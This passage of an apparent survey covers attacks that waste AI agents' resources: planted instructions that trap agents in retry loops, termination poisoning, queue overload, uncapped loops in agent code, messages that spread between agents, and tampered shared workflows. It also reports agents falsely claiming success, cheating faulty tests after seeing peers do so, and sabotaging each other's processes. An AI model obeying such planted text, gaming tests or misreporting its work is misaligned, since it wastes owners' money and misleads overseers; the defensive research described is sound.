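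A company that approves every new tool is harder to attack through a registry. Its main risk is that an attacker takes over the server of a supplier it already trusts, or that the supplier's owner decides to cheat.

### What the attacker gains

Most of these attacks harm the victim without earning the attacker money. If 7,000 people each used the Clawdrain skill once a day with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the strongest setting, together they would lose up to about $1,870 a day, none of which would go to the skill's publisher.

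Once a skill is on the victim's machine, the same publisher would gain more by stealing than by wasting tokens. eSecurity Planet's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* describes skills that secretly sent the agent's credentials to an outside server. *ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious instructions in the same registry, identifies credit card numbers and cryptocurrency wallets as other things a publisher could take. A stolen key to a model provider would also let the attacker run any job at the victim's expense, without hiding it inside somebody else's task.

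The attack in *LeechHijack* earns the attacker very little per question. An extra question typically used over 6,000 tokens, largely because the model also had to read the user's history. At $2 per million tokens, that costs the victim a little over a cent. The attacker could buy a more reliable answer for less, since a multiple-choice question sent on its own needs far fewer tokens. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest sending each question to several victims and comparing the answers, which would improve accuracy but multiply the number of victims needed. The attack is worthwhile only if the tool is widely used or the attacker wants the work to run under other people's accounts.

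A competitor or saboteur would more plausibly use the other attacks, because their purpose is to cause the victim a loss. The customer in *OverServe* pays the same subscription however often the agent checks the directory, so each further request costs the attacker almost nothing. A tool supplier that charges per call would have a simpler motive, since the owner of the payment company's verification service could charge six times as much by requiring six calls instead of one.

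## Task overload and loops that run to the iteration limit

Task overload means giving an agent, or the queue that feeds it, more tasks, or longer ones, than its limits allow, so that legitimate work fails or waits. The attacks in the previous section mostly raise the cost of a run but let the agent finish. When a run doesn't finish, the owner still pays for it but gets no result.

### How a run gets stuck

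Agents often get stuck repeating a failed tool call, even when no one is attacking them. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a test of agents that use scientific tools, measured how well agents avoided repeating an identical call, and the score was only 35.7%. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one agent had decided by turn 71 to give up because the system no longer responded to its tool calls. Giving up also required a tool call, so the agent kept announcing that it was giving up.

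Instructions can also contradict each other. Suppose a tool description requires the payment agent to lock an order before paying for it, but the finance system rejects payments on locked orders. Every payment will fail if the agent follows the instruction. Other goals are impossible, such as paying against an order number that doesn't exist. Some keep growing, as when a supplier's checklist gains a new item for each one the agent completes.

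A stuck agent can neglect the rest of its task. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), which tests agents that work across several devices, some agents kept retrying one failing part until they reached the step or time limit, and never started the later parts.

### Causing the failure on purpose

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) exploited this weakness in *Breaking Agents* by adding an instruction to repeat the previous action many times, so that the agent would loop until it reached its iteration limit. In 144 simulated test cases, the share of tasks that failed rose from 15.3% to 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% for GPT-4, and from 10.5% to 88.1% for Claude-2.

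Those figures overstate the danger from an outsider, because the instruction was part of the user's own request. The researchers also built a working email agent. The looping instruction made the agent fail 90% of the time when placed in the user's request, but only 20% of the time when it arrived in an email. For an agent that analysed spreadsheet files, the rates were 85% and 0%. The agents themselves judged whether they had completed each task, although the researchers checked a sample by hand.

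All these models are now very old. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed a single planted instruction, so an attacker today would probably need a subtler method.

### Persuading the model that it has not finished

A subtler attack interferes with how the model decides when to stop. In most agents, the model bases that decision on a context that includes outside text, so an attacker can plant text that leads it to treat the task as unfinished. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this attack termination poisoning.

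The tests used ten kinds of text meant to keep an agent looping. Some report a completion score that always falls short, and others set out phases that never end. One makes two answers depend on each other, and another has the agent verify its own verification. The tests covered eight models, with simulated tool results and 60 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require several tools.

On average, the agents took 2.33 times as many steps as usual. Praise that told the agent it was making excellent progress and should keep exploring had the largest effect, at 2.71 times. Circular prerequisites had the smallest, at 1.99 times, and slightly shortened runs on one model.

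Xu and colleagues then built an automated attacker. It sends a model a few trivial questions to test which kinds of persuasion work on it, writes text to suit the task, and revises the text after each failure. The table shows the average increase in steps.

| Model | Fixed texts | Automated attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.74× | 4.31× |
| GPT-4o | 3.08× | 3.73× |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.50× | 3.87× |
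| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08× | 4.22× |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1.73× | 3.34× |
| GLM-5 | 1.31× | 2.61× |
| Grok-4 | 3.36× | 4.07× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95× | 2.49× |

The average for the automated attacker was 3.57 times, with a peak of 25. Gemini 3 Pro looked fairly resistant to the fixed texts but had the largest increase once the attacker could tailor them. However, the automated attacker could read the agent's reasoning and actions after a failure, and it had up to 60 attempts per task. Someone emailing the payment agent can't see its reasoning or actions, so they would need a similar agent of their own to practise on.

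Multiplying the number of steps by 3.57 would lengthen the six-step payment run to about 21 steps, just over its limit of 20. Payments are probably harder to attack this way than the average task, because the attacks added fewer steps to tasks with checkable answers. False claims of authority multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but only by 1.68 on mathematics. The payment agent can check whether the finance system accepted a request, but an agent researching a supplier's reputation has no similar way to confirm that it has finished, so it can keep reading more pages.

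Asking the model for regular progress reports has problems too. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a host that required progress markers ended 22.7% of runs because a marker was missing, typically before the work was complete. It ended only 1.6% because the model claimed completion prematurely. The paper recommends against relying on the model's report alone to decide when a run ends if the host can determine this from trusted events, such as a confirmation from the finance system.

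### A failed payment retried until step 20

Suppose one email to the accounts mailbox contains two invoices from the same supplier. In steps 1 to 4, the agent fetches the email, opens both invoices, looks up both orders and checks the bank details. It files the first payment in step 5 and the second in step 6, but the finance system rejects the second because the invoice is one euro higher than the order.

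The agent looks for an explanation in the order database. The supplier has written in the delivery note that the order total is about to be corrected and that the customer should file again. The agent reads this in step 7, files again in step 8 and gets the same result. It then alternates between checking the note and filing the payment. Step 20 is its eighth attempt at the second payment. The host carries out that call and then stops the run, so it never returns the last error to the model.

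The run has used all its steps and, with tool results of the average length assumed earlier, about 440,000 input tokens instead of the usual 48,000. Only the first payment will go out that night. The finance system has recorded eight rejected requests. If the email had contained a third invoice, the agent would not have reached it.

The iteration limit stopped the agent, which might otherwise have kept filing until morning. But the limit can only end the run. The second invoice is still unpaid, so the attack has succeeded if the attacker wanted to delay that payment.

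Restarting the run automatically could pay the first invoice twice, and the new run could then use its last 15 steps on the second invoice.

### False reports of completion

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent that can't finish should explain what it accomplished and why it stopped, suggest what to do next, and save its state so that someone can resume the task. The payment agent can't write that explanation once the host has stopped it. If the framework requires a best answer at the limit, the agent can write a summary, but the summary may be wrong.

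Recent agents often report success when they have failed. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested coding agents on long projects, with models including Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra. In 52% of the steps they failed, the agents reported the step as complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. They did the same in 73% of the steps they passed, so a clean report was fairly weak evidence that a step had passed. The two Claude models reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, compared with at most 37% for the other models.

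Those failures show that an agent can write a false report without an attacker or deadline pressure. Few of them came from running out of time, so they don't show what an agent would write at an iteration limit.

Such reports often describe the work correctly but misstate the result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000, then told the user to search again to see everything. The agent had made the change, but the user's screen still requested 100 results. Overstated success accounted for 235 (69.3%) of the unfaithful claims in that study. The payment agent could make the same mistake by writing that it had "submitted both invoices", which would be true even if the finance system had rejected one.

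### A queue with ten workers

A company with many invoices would run several copies of the agent, called workers, which take emails from a shared queue. An attack on one run would also delay other people's invoices.

Suppose there are ten workers and a normal run takes 60 seconds, so together they finish 10 runs a minute. A run driven to its limit takes 500 seconds, because it has more steps and each step is slower. If a tenth of the runs are attacked, the average run takes

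0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 500 = 104 seconds

and the workers finish 10 × 60 / 104, or about 5.8 runs a minute. Only 5.2 of those are genuine. The attacked runs are a tenth of the total but take up nearly half of the workers' time.

If eight genuine emails arrive every minute, the workers normally have a fifth of their time to spare. During this attack, the backlog of genuine emails would grow by about 170 an hour.

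The attacker could cause trouble with far fewer emails. The workers have 120 worker-seconds to spare each minute, and one hostile email about every four minutes would use up that time. That is about 14 an hour among 480 genuine ones, so a filter that looks for floods of email would probably miss them.

The damage depends heavily on how long an attacked run can last. If all 20 steps took as long as normal ones, an attacked run would end after 200 seconds and the workers would finish 8.1 runs a minute. If the company doubled the step limit to help with complicated invoices, and attacked runs then took 1,000 seconds, the workers would finish 3.9 runs a minute. Automatically retrying every failed run once would slow the queue just as much.

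### Loops that no limit covers

In the cases so far, the iteration limit ended each run. Hou and colleagues looked for agents in which it wouldn't. They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a repeating path keeps triggering model calls, tool calls, handoffs between agents or other workflow steps, and no effective limit covers that path. Every agent has a loop, so a loop alone is not a failure. It counts as one when only the model's output, a tool result or something else outside the program's control determines whether it stops, even if it does eventually stop.

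Their tool, IAL-Scan, reads a project's source code without running it. It first translates the code into a common format, because each framework expresses loops differently and many have no visible loop in the code. It then builds a graph of which steps can lead to which others and looks for cycles. It keeps the cycles that the agent can reach and that either make costly calls or add to the history. For each of these, it identifies what determines whether the cycle repeats and checks whether a limit applies to the whole cycle.

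An iteration limit on one agent doesn't limit a loop between agents. Suppose one agent writes a report, a second grades it, and the first rewrites it until the grade is good enough. Capping the writer at ten turns per draft doesn't limit the number of drafts.

One of the confirmed failures is in Bisheng, an open-source platform for building agents. The code that connects Bisheng to Moonshot's models contains its own loop. Each time the model stops to request a web search, the code adds the request to the history and calls the model again. The loop ends only when the model stops requesting tools, because the code has no timeout and no cap on the number of searches. From the outside, the whole loop looks like a single call to the model. If the payment agent used similar code, its limit of 20 steps would count the entire loop as one step.

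Hou and colleagues used a tool to scan 6,549 Python projects from GitHub. The analysis found 340 suspicious cycles, which GPT-5.5 filtered down to 74. Two of the researchers then read the code for each and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, or 0.7% of those scanned. The failures involved all eight frameworks that the tool supports. The most common kinds were retries without a cap (17), repeated tool calls without a cap (16) and conversations between agents without a turn limit (14). In 65 of the 68 cases, the loop could run up the bill for model calls.

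The confirmation means that the code has no effective limit, not that anyone saw the loop run out of control, and some of these loops may nearly always stop after a turn or two. But 0.7% is probably too low, because two simpler methods based on language models found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed, and the tool can't read other programming languages or frameworks. The filter is also inconsistent, keeping only 64 and 60 of the 68 real failures in two repeat runs.

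A more basic limitation of reading the code is that it can't show whether a run is making progress. The payment agent's eight attempts at the same invoice wouldn't count as an infinite agentic loop, because the 20-step limit covers them. The tool also can't evaluate a stopping rule that depends on the meaning of a text, such as stopping once the supplier's reply sounds satisfied.

### A hundred retries on an attacker's advice

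In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a loop can consume when the host sets no limit on steps. The victim is a coding agent diagnosing a failing test. The test calls a service that another team runs but the attacker controls. The service returns an error message that attributes the failure to an incomplete cache and recommends rebuilding the cache and running the test again. The message adds that the test will keep failing until a certain attempt, and that the agent should not stop before then. Because the service is live, it can repeat this advice after every failure.

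The attacker set the number of attempts to 50 or 100. The table shows the tokens used in successful attacks. Its last column shows the share of 15 trials in which the agent completed all 100 attempts.

| Model | Ordinary run | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | Increase at 100 | Success at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5,500 | 1.23 million | 2.7 million | 491× | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6,200 | 1.46 million | 3.5 million | 561× | 93.3% |
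| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5,100 | 1.60 million | 4.0 million | 783× | 100% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 3,700 | 1.88 million | 4.9 million | 1,340× | 86.7% |
| Codestral-2508 | 9,500 | 13.2 million | 45.0 million | 4,755× | 93.3% |

The largest of these averages would cost $90 and the smallest $5.40, at $2 per million tokens without cache discounts. Doubling the attempts multiplied token use by 2.2 to 3.4, as expected when the host resends a growing history.

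The large factors reflect the design of the test as much as the models. The attacker chose the number of attempts, and a limit of 20 steps would normally have ended the run long before the hundredth attempt. The averages also exclude every run in which the agent ignored the advice. If those runs were included, GPT-5.4-mini's average would be about 1.4 million tokens instead of 2.7 million.

The attack also worked on commercial coding agents in their default configurations, which allowed these actions without human approval. It succeeded in 46.7% of trials on Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 80% on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fu and colleagues stopped it on both models in their own test software by adding a rule against retry loops that somebody else prescribes, and the rule didn't block comparable legitimate work. However, they wrote the rule with this attack in mind. A general warning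 about misleading error messages did little against the study's ten attacks overall.

### When the agent rewrites its own failed program

In the *CARI* test, the service gave the agent bad advice after each failure. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) needed only one contradictory tool description, which the agent read before it started.

One study examined a newer way of using MCP tools. Instead of calling one tool at a time and reading each result, the agent writes a short program that makes all the calls, and the host runs it. This saves tokens because the intermediate results stay out of the context. If the program fails, the host gives the model the error message and the model writes a new version.

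In the attack, a malicious server offers a tool that opens a database connection. The tool's description requires the agent to refresh the session immediately afterwards, supposedly to validate the connection. Refreshing the session cancels the connection, so the next query fails. The agent writes a new program, follows the same instruction and fails again. With GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the agent kept producing new programs without ever running the user's query.

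Felendler and colleagues argue that the newer design makes this worse because the rewriting is automatic. When an agent calls tools one at a time, a person can step in between failed attempts. Someone who saw the connection fail twice right after a refresh would probably suggest skipping the refresh. The model won't skip it while it treats the description as a rule.

That argument is based on the design, and the study didn't measure how often people step in. It also applies only if somebody is watching. Nobody is watching the payment workflow, so under either design the agent would have to handle the error without human help. The normal process in the newer design also includes a retry limit, which would stop the loop if the developer had set one that worked.

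### Resources that outlast the run

The iteration count resets with every run, but files left on disk stay there until something deletes them. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, studies how agents use up memory and disk space on their host machines and classifies these resources by when the agent releases them.

| Lifetime | When the agent releases the resource | What an attacker has to do |
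|---|---|---|
| Short-lived | After one request | Use everything up in a single request |
| Long-lived | At the end of the chat session | Keep adding to the same session |
| Full-lifecycle | Never | Keep coming back, in any number of sessions |

A single request could make one agent repeatedly load the same huge web page into memory. Another agent kept a copy of every database result until the session ended. By default, it didn't send these copies back to the model, so the model's context limit didn't stop them from piling up.

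Storage, the third kind of resource, is the hardest to protect with limits on individual runs. One popular agent can download files for jobs such as literature reviews. Its developers had limited the number of turns in a session and the time for each download to 30 seconds, enough for a file of about 300 MB. Both limits worked as intended, but the agent never deleted the files, so an attacker could keep using up storage by opening new sessions and downloading more files.

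On a machine with 10 GB of free disk space, 34 such downloads would fill the disk in about 17 minutes. A terabyte would take a little over a day to fill. The payment agent could have the same problem if it saved every attachment it opened, and ordinary suppliers would eventually fill the disk without meaning to.

Luo and colleagues built a tool, AgentDoS, to find these weaknesses. It first searches the code for places where the agent stores user-influenced data without a size limit. A language model then writes ordinary-looking requests aimed at those places and revises them according to how much memory or disk space they use. If the resource lasts for a session, the tool keeps adding to one session. For the other two kinds of resource, it opens a new session each time. It reports a vulnerability only when the agent stops responding.

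The researchers tested 20 popular open-source agents, all running on GPT-4.1, and found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of them. The test machines had only the minimum hardware that each agent required, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space if the developers hadn't specified any. A better-equipped server would take longer to fail, but it would still fail eventually if the agent never deletes anything.

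The choice of model probably matters less here than in the other tests, because the fault is in the host. A request to download and summarize a file is harmless in itself, so even a careful model would have little reason to refuse it. Bisheng was among the four agents in which AgentDoS found nothing, but the tool checks memory and disk space, not loops of model calls like the one IAL-Scan found in Bisheng.

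Stricter limits can also interfere with legitimate work. An agent that may download only a few files can't complete a large literature review, and developers often keep intermediate files because they can't predict what the agent will need later.

The attacker can also make someone else appear responsible. Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who nearly fills the disk and then leaves. When the next honest user asks for an ordinary download, the disk runs out of space and the agent fails. In the logs, the failure appears to follow directly from that user's request.

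## How trouble spreads between agents that work together

A company with many kinds of invoice might split the payment job among several agents. One reads the mailbox, another checks orders and bank details, a third files the payments, and a coordinator assigns the work. Each has its own context and 20-step limit. This makes complicated jobs easier to organize, but it lets a mistake or an attacker's text reach agents that never open an email.

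### What changes when agents delegate

An agent treats a message from another agent like any other text in its context. Suppose the mailbox agent is deceived by the email about a changed bank account and tells the payment agent that the supplier has new, confirmed details. The payment agent doesn't receive the hidden paragraph, and its context may not show that the claim came from an email.

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of specialist agents given the same tasks and tools. In one test, an email led to a fake Amazon sign-in page. With GPT-5.4, the single agent submitted the user's stored password in 11% of runs, and the team did so in 69%. Malla and Siby think the team did worse because each handoff dropped details that might have raised suspicion. Splitting the job made much difference only with GPT-5.4, since the other three models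 submitted the password in at least 92% of runs, whether as a single agent or as a team.

Agents that work together are also harder to oversee. The host may limit how many steps each agent takes but not the total for the whole job. Messages between agents may be logged, but nobody reads them during an unattended run. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that when one event sets off a cascade across five agents, even working out what happened takes careful logging.

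### How delegation multiplies work

If each agent starts three others, the first agent starts 3, those start 9, and those start 27. Three levels of delegation therefore add

3 + 9 + 27 = 39 runs

Including the first agent, three levels make 40 runs, which can use 800 steps without any agent exceeding its limit of 20. At 440,000 input tokens per full run, as calculated earlier, those 40 runs would process 17.6 million input tokens. A fourth level would add 81 runs. An attacker could try to trigger this growth with one email that asks for something easy to divide, such as a check of every invoice since 2019.

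Even when nothing goes wrong, a team of agents uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, according to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, because agents duplicate context, send each other messages and summarize results. A budget for the whole job would limit the total, and *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) proposes one that agents can't reset by retrying or making a new plan. The section after next covers such budgets.

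Agents can also keep delegating a task without doing any of the work. *LCM* (2026) describes an agent that hands its entire task to a helper with the same instructions. That helper hands the task to another, and so on. The paper proposes a guard that requires a helper to state which part of the work it will hand over and which part it will keep before it can start another helper. No runaway delegation occurred in the paper's tests. But the guard doesn't apply when an agent splits a task into parallel pieces, so it might not prevent the tree of 40 runs.

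*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) points out that each new agent with authority to act adds another chance of an irreversible failure.

### Pile-ups and feuds without an attacker

Agents that share a model tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same moment chose the same name for their code branch. That is harmless, but the same tendency can overload a shared service. In another experiment, agents that had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity, and had no other way to coordinate, wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

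Agents can also keep each other busy. One writes a finding in a shared file, another adds a follow-up, and the first responds to that. Anthropic calls this a reactive loop and recommends a time limit, or a rule that ends the job after several rounds without new findings. Unlike in the single-agent loops in the previous section, each agent is responding to something new.

Conflicting instructions caused worse behaviour. Anthropic instructed three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. Each agent assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents killed each other's processes, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own code. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

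### A message that blocks one agent after another

An attacker can deliberately make agents keep each other busy. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a message that leads an agent to repeat it. The agent's reply returns as its own input on the next turn, so it keeps repeating the message instead of working. The reply also goes to the agent's neighbours, which start doing the same. In principle, the message can spread to every agent the first one can reach, directly or through others. Its wording looks harmless, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests is unlikely to refuse it.

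The researchers tested this in AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks for groups of agents, with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They compared it with an older instruction that tells an agent to repeat the last action many times and ask other agents to do the same. The table gives the range across the four models for five network shapes.

| Network shape | Agents blocked by CORBA | Agents blocked by the older instruction | Turns until CORBA peaked |
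|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 78–88% | 43–45% | 5.5–6.7 |
| Ring | 85–98% | 47–57% | 4.4–5.5 |
| Tree | 57–92% | 37–52% | 4.9–7.6 |
| Star | 92–98% | 72–82% | 3.7–4.4 |
| Random links | 67–75% | 32–57% | 5.8–6.3 |

CORBA's advantage was smaller when all agents could read a shared history, because the older instruction then reached everyone too. In groups of ten, CORBA blocked 30% to 79% of agents in AutoGen and 36% to 92% in Camel. In groups of five AutoGen agents running GPT-3.5-Turbo, it blocked 22%, while the older instruction blocked 74%.

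All four models are now obsolete, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. The effect of network shape may last longer. In a star, every message passes through one central agent, and Anthropic notes that when a coordinator fails, everything halts. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) tested attempts by one agent to sway five others. The attempts succeeded 65% of the time when that agent was at the centre of a star, 33% when all agents could talk to each other, and 24% when it was at the edge of a star. A company would therefore do better to have an agent at the edge read outside email than the coordinator.

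### Later attacks and defences

Later work suggests that newer models resist text that spreads itself, though some resist it better than others. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues gave one agent in a team of six a set of beliefs and told it to spread them. Belief in the supremacy of AI spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Less harmful beliefs, such as devotion to whales, spread more widely. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. The researchers consider the threat real but currently limited.

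A different attack, Malla and Siby's "Telephone Loop", crashed teams of agents that used some of the same models. It needs only two web pages. A shopping agent looking for customer reviews reaches a site that asks for its role and says that a second agent must verify the visit. The shopping agent delegates the verification to a research agent, which opens another page. That page tells the research agent to hand a survey back to the shopping agent. The shopping agent is still waiting for an answer to its first request, so the framework, CrewAI, ends up with an unanswered tool call and the run crashes. The attack can't work on a single agent, which has no other agent to delegate to.

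| Model | Ordinary instructions | Added security instructions | Added planning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 67% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table shows the share of runs that crashed, with 12 runs for each figure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned the user in 92% of its runs. The two GPT models never did, so their owner would see only a technical error. The crash depends on how CrewAI handles delegation, so another framework might keep passing the survey back and forth, or reject the second request.

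Developers can also check messages between agents. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) describes a defence that blocked 94.8% of attacks on average, with better results in densely connected groups than in chains and rings. *MAS-Shield* (2025) concentrates its checks on the most critical agents to save effort, and reports a recovery rate of 92.5%. Each figure covers a mixture of attacks, so neither shows how well the defence would stop a blocking message like CORBA's. Isolating an agent after it has leaked data doesn't recover the data, so *SAIGuard* (2026) estimates a message's effect on the group before delivering it. But if one service checks all the traffic, it becomes a target itself. *From Shield to Target* (2026) found that attackers could overload such a service through agents' messages.

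### Altered instructions in a shared library

Agents can affect each other without exchanging messages. In some systems, agents upload records of their runs to a shared library, where software turns the records into reusable workflows. An agent with an unfamiliar task downloads a workflow and follows it. Anyone who alters that workflow can mislead every agent that uses it.

In *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks*, Li, Chen and Li (2026) studied an attacker who controls the library of shared workflows and possibly a few of the agents that contribute to it. The attacker can delete, insert, change or reorder steps. For example, an invoice workflow might file the payment before checking the bank details. All the usual steps are there, so someone skimming the list could easily miss the problem.

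The tests used mathematics, programming and fact-checking problems. The table shows accuracy on a mixture of all three.

| Model | Correct workflow | Step deleted | Step inserted | Step changed | Steps reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-13B | 77.6% | 19.7% | 22.3% | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 10.8% | 12.4% | 12.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 14.0% | 15.9% | 18.8% | 16.6% |

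The largest loss came from reordering, which cut LongChat-13B's accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 83.53% to 10.37%. The models tested are small and old, and they probably depend heavily on the workflow. A stronger model might detect a missing step and solve the problem another way.

In the proposed defence, each contributing agent signs its trajectory with a private key. Someone who controls the library can still change the trajectory, but the signature will no longer match. An agent that downloads a workflow also gets several signed trajectories of runs that support it. Before each step, the agent checks the signatures, and a second model checks whether the step and its place in the order match those runs. If too few runs match, the agent stops. To save time, it downloads only the trajectories for the branch it is about to follow.

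This check caught 79.97% of altered workflows on average. It also rejected between 8% and 23% of the correct ones, depending on the type of problem, and each false alarm stops legitimate work. Using more than about ten trajectories per step barely improved detection. Checking added 8% to 20% to the time per task in one test, but took up to 382 seconds in another, on workflows with up to six branching points.

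A signature proves who submitted a trajectory and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the run was good. The defence therefore assumes that most contributors are honest and filters out suspicious trajectories before building workflows. The filter classified 92.78% of trajectories correctly in a test where 90% were valid, so it was only 2.78 percentage points more accurate than accepting every trajectory.

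### Cheating that agents learn from teammates

Bad conduct can spread between agents without any tampering. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session as one agent. The experiments concern cheating that agents pick up from their peers when no outsider has broken in and their own instructions forbid it.

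Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. It could submit honest code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

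An automatic check applied the label "accepted" when code passed the visible tests. Agents seem to have treated the label as permission to cheat, though the record also showed them how. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw the rejected cheats in the record still cheated. Catching a cheat is not enough to prevent more cheating if other agents can still read it.

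Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. But the cheating didn't always persist. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

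Some models cheated far more than others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Other Claude models did cheat in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), where agents were shown ten programs written by a teammate that had learned to cheat in training. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 84.9% of its own submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Cheating also spread through shared memory and written plans. Code review reduced it, but reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

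All of this evidence comes from programming. If it carries over to other work, a company can't judge a team of agents by testing them one at a time. Suppose one payment agent splits an invoice for 8,000 euros to avoid needing a second signature, and the finance system accepts both halves. Other agents that read the payment log would see that this method works, because the log marks both halves as accepted.

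Warnings from honest agents helped, but mostly when they came before a cheat was marked as accepted. With a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, and 82% copied one marked as accepted. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and getting any warnings to the team before then. In the payment example, that would mean checking for split invoices before the log records the payments as accepted.

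## Why these attacks are hard to detect

A hostile run is hard to recognize early because most attacks that waste resources lead the agent to do ordinary kinds of work, only more of it than the task needs. Early detection would allow the host to stop the run before the bill grew or other agents copied anything from it.

### What hostile and honest runs have in common

Companies usually judge an agent by its results, and the run with the six-stage bank verification ended in a correct payment. *Bounded Autonomy* counts such an attack as a success even if the agent completes the task, because the excess cost is the harm. Someone watching the tool calls might notice the extra ones, but nobody watches them in an unattended run.

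Checking steps one at a time doesn't help much either, because long documents do continue on another page and a failed call is often worth retrying. Someone can see the waste only by comparing the whole run with what the task required, which is hard to know in advance.

Tasks can also use many tokens without an attack. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 500 coding problems, with four attempts at each. Across a model's attempts at the same problem, the run that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest on average, and 30 times as many in extreme cases. The strongest setting of the Clawdrain skill multiplied input by 2.87 to 16.4, so an owner who looked only at the total could mistake an attacked run for a normal run with high token use.

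The difficulty of a task doesn't reliably predict how many tokens it will use. Of the problems that experts thought would take a person under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models also predicted their own token use poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.39, and their estimates were consistently too low.

The runs that used many tokens also showed some of the same signs as attacks. The agents kept viewing and editing the same files, and they used more tokens on problems that no model solved than on those that every model solved. For Kimi-K2, the difference was about two million tokens. Bai and colleagues suggest that models have no reliable way to recognize an unsolvable task and stop early.

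Billing data may arrive too late to help. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, bases its cost alerts on billing data that it updates at least once a day, and it warns customers that their costs can pass a threshold before it sends the alert. According to *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, Google's monthly spending caps take effect after a delay of about ten minutes, and customers pay for any excess in the meantime. In the earlier queue example, an attacked payment run took 500 seconds, so it would end before the cap took effect. A host that counts tokens as each response arrives avoids this delay, but it still needs a way to decide which counts are suspicious.

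### What reaching the iteration limit reveals

Suppose three payment runs reach step 20 on the same night, and the host reports the same error for all three. The first began with an email containing 15 genuine invoices. In the second, every request failed because an update to the finance system had broken the payment tool. In the third, instructions in a supplier's delivery note repeatedly directed the agent to resubmit a rejected payment. The error alone doesn't distinguish the attack in the third run from the ordinary causes of the other two.

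The trajectories contain more information. A series of accepted payments distinguishes the run with 15 invoices from the others. The other two both contain repeated rejections, and the main difference is the delivery note. But an honest supplier about to correct an order might have written the same note. The record doesn't show the supplier's intentions, so someone may have to phone to find out.

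Agents also get stuck in loops when no tool is broken and there is no attacker. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call repeated with the same arguments and returning the same result. On a set of tasks called CodeGym, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history, and in 57.3% when the host summarized the history to save space. Lost records explain part of the increase. When the researchers deleted the record of the latest call from a summarized history, the model repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was there.

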